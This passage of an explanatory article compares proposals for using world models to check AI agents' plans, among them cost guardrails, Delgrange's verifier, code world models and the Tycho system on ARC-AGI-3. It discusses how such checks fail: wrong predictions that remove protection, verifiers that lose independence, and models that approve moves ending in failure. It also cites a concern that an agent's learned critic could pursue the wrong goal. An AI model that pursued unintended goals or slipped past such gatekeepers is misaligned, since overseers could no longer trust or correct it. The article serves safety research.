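If the world model predicts a 50% chance that the cup will fall, the guardrail adds a penalty of 50 for releasing it, and the arm will probably do something else. If the model wrongly predicts that the cup will stay put, the guardrail adds no penalty, so the same error that makes the plan attractive also removes the protection against it. This kind of guardrail can restrain an agent that predicts harm correctly, but it can't independently check the predictions.

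Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticizes the objectives themselves. Engineers can write a cost function for a low battery, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably represents human welfare. The agent's critic module, which learns from past costs, may also generalize in ways the engineers didn't intend. So even with a perfect world model, the agent could pursue the wrong goal.

### Certifying the model as well as the plan

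A certificate would be more informative if it included a measure of the model's reliability. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes an agent that learns a simplified world model while a verifier checks both the specification and the quality of the simplification.

Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting anyone. Engineers write this requirement in formal logic, and software converts it into a reward. The robot learns a policy and compresses its observations into a set of states small enough for the verifier to analyse. The verifier then calculates how likely the policy is to meet the requirement in the model and how far the model may depart from the real warehouse.

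The verifier's result guarantees something about the real warehouse only if there is also a limit on how much the simplification can distort that result. If the verifier finds a 99% chance of a delivery without a collision, and the simplification can distort that figure by at most 3 percentage points, the real chance is at least 96%.

The limit also has to apply where the robot plans to go. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot might find a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe because its training data included no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark that route as uncertified. The verifier's feedback could then direct the robot to collect more data. The robot could also keep every model that fits its data and adopt a new policy only if all of them predict an improvement.

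This is a research agenda, and Delgrange hasn't built the whole system. In earlier studies, researchers trained world models with measurable error, but current estimates of that error are overly cautious and often assume that the agent keeps visiting the same kinds of state.

The proposal also loses much of the independence that a separate gatekeeper would have. The agent learns the model from its own experience, and Delgrange describes the verifier as "no longer an external auditor". If a blocked corridor makes the original requirement impossible to meet, a language model rewrites the requirement and generates a new world model to match. A verifier can confirm that the new requirement and model are consistent, but someone outside the loop would need to check that the requirement is still acceptable.

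### World models written as code

Small world models that people can read already exist. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) give a language model a written list of rules and have it write a program that computes the next state. They accept the program if it has the right form and runs without breaking conditions set in advance, such as the condition that a count never falls below zero. A second language model can also review the program.

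One of their environments simulates a software project where each step adds one bug for every four full units of accumulated technical debt. The score after 12 steps is the work shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt. The researchers planned in different models and carried out the chosen actions in the true environment.

| How the planner chose actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead in the true environment | 7.5 |
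| Looking three steps ahead in the synthesized code | 7.5 |
| A fixed rule with no model | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model predicting each state | 0.0 |

The code did as well as the true environment because it reproduced the rules exactly. The bottom score is harder to interpret because the program running the test assumed that nothing had changed whenever it couldn't parse the language model's reply. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore mixes false predictions with badly formatted ones. The language model also looked only two steps ahead, because each episode took 86 seconds to plan, compared with 0.03 seconds for the code. The test shows that planning with a bad model can be worse than using no model, but not how much of the harm came from false predictions.

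"Verified" also means less here than in a formal proof. Passing the checks shows that a program runs and meets the stated conditions, but a program with the wrong rules can do both. In one test, a small language model with 3 billion parameters wrote programs that all passed the checks, but none was correct in every case. In another test, comparing the answers of several independently written programs caught every error, though this method would miss a mistake that all the programs shared.

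Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew. A model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, wrote programs that were correct on 100% of test cases with four interacting rules, 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. These conditions are favorable because someone has already written down the rules. When the researchers withheld the rules and supplied only recorded transitions, accuracy in the software project fell from 100% to 43%, and two larger models did no better.

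The recordings didn't contain enough information. Suppose the program has to work out whether one bug appears for every four units of debt or every eight. Both rules add no bugs until debt reaches four units, when the first adds one and the second still adds none. Random actions rarely build up enough debt to reveal the difference.

In a test with 108 candidate rules, random actions failed to identify two of five hidden rules within the step limit. A policy that chose actions to tell the candidates apart identified all five, in 11.2 steps on average. So an auditor who can choose the experiments may learn more than one who has a better model but only a fixed set of recordings.

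### Why replaying the past isn't enough

A simple memorizing program in the same study exactly reproduced all eight test runs when the actions resembled its training data, but it was right only 30% of the time on test cases chosen to cover every rule. Even a perfect match to the record can therefore be misleading.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) shows how this happens while an agent is acting. Its system plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A language model writes a Python program that represents each game's rules and goal, and the system tests the program by replaying the moves made so far. If the program passes, a planner can search it for a winning sequence of moves.

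In one game, a bar of 64 cells shows how many moves remain, but it is rounded to whole cells, so the agent can't read the exact number. After the first move the bar shrinks to 63 cells, which is consistent with any starting budget from 43 to 127 moves. After the second it shrinks to 61 cells, which narrows the range to 43 to 51. Nine models now reproduce everything the agent has seen, but each predicts a different end to the game.

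Later in the same game, the agent's model fit all the evidence so far. It predicted that the player could safely enter a square occupied by a moving guard because the guard would step away. The move was safe, but the guard didn't step away; the contact destroyed it. This mistake came to light only when the agent tried the move. After a repair, the model matched all 168 moves that Tycho could grade, and a 12-move plan based on it completed the level.

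A wrong model can also rule out good plans. In another game, the agent assumed that every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states reachable under this assumption found no way to win. The agent then guessed that each piston extends away from the surface that holds it, tested the guess with moves that were useful anyway, and finished the level in 45 moves, compared with a human baseline of 132.

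Lehmann and colleagues compared three ways of maintaining a world model, all using the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Across the three runs, agents made 22 moves that ended in "game over" when a working model was already available. The models predicted none of these endings, which is the most worrying result for a safety check because a gatekeeper relying on them would have approved all 22 moves. Twenty-two is a small number, but agents that survive have few recorded deaths to learn from.

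Matching more transitions didn't lead to a higher score, either. When Tycho repaired the model automatically after every failed check, the model matched 88.1% of the transitions it could be tested on, compared with 16.2% when the agent decided when to ask for a repair. Yet the agent's overall score, which rewards finishing levels in few moves, was 83.07 with automatic repair and 88.49 when the agent decided. Each figure comes from one run over 25 games, and the difference in score could easily depend on which games the benchmark includes.

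This is partly because a replay tests the rules but may not test the goal. In one game, the agent's model repeatedly reproduced the observed movements exactly, but the agent had never seen a level completed. It guessed at the goal, planned towards each wrong guess and finished no levels in 314 moves. With automatic repair, the agent completed all eight levels of that game, so the model's accuracy was not harmful in itself.

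### Who builds the model, and what people still have to trust

The proposals differ most in how far they separate the model from the agent.

| Proposal | Who builds the model | What gets checked | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Engineers, or AI tools under expert review | Whether the agent's behaviour meets the specification in the model | The model, the specification and the proof checker |
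| Scientist AI | A separate system trained to predict | The estimated probability that an action causes harm | The system's theories and its understanding of harm |
| Objective-driven AI | The agent | The predicted cost of each plan, including guardrails | The agent's predictions and the costs |
| Delgrange's proposal | The agent, alongside a verifier | The specification and the model's error | The error estimate and any rewritten specification |
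| Code world models | A language model working from written rules | The program's form, stated conditions and test cases | The written rules and untested cases |
| Tycho | The agent or a helper model | Agreement with past moves | Predictions about untried moves, and the inferred goal |

Building a world model separately protects it from the agent's influence, but the model can still be inaccurate. Engineers who have never watched the arm work may leave out something the arm's own model learned in the first hour, such as a slippery patch on the shelf. A gatekeeper could use the agent's recordings to fill such gaps, if someone also tests actions the agent had reasons to avoid.

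Formal verification reduces how much people have to check but makes the remaining checks more important. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. It also has to handle certificates that pass from one organization to another. A company that buys the arm needs good reason to believe that the proof covers this arm with its current software, not an earlier version.
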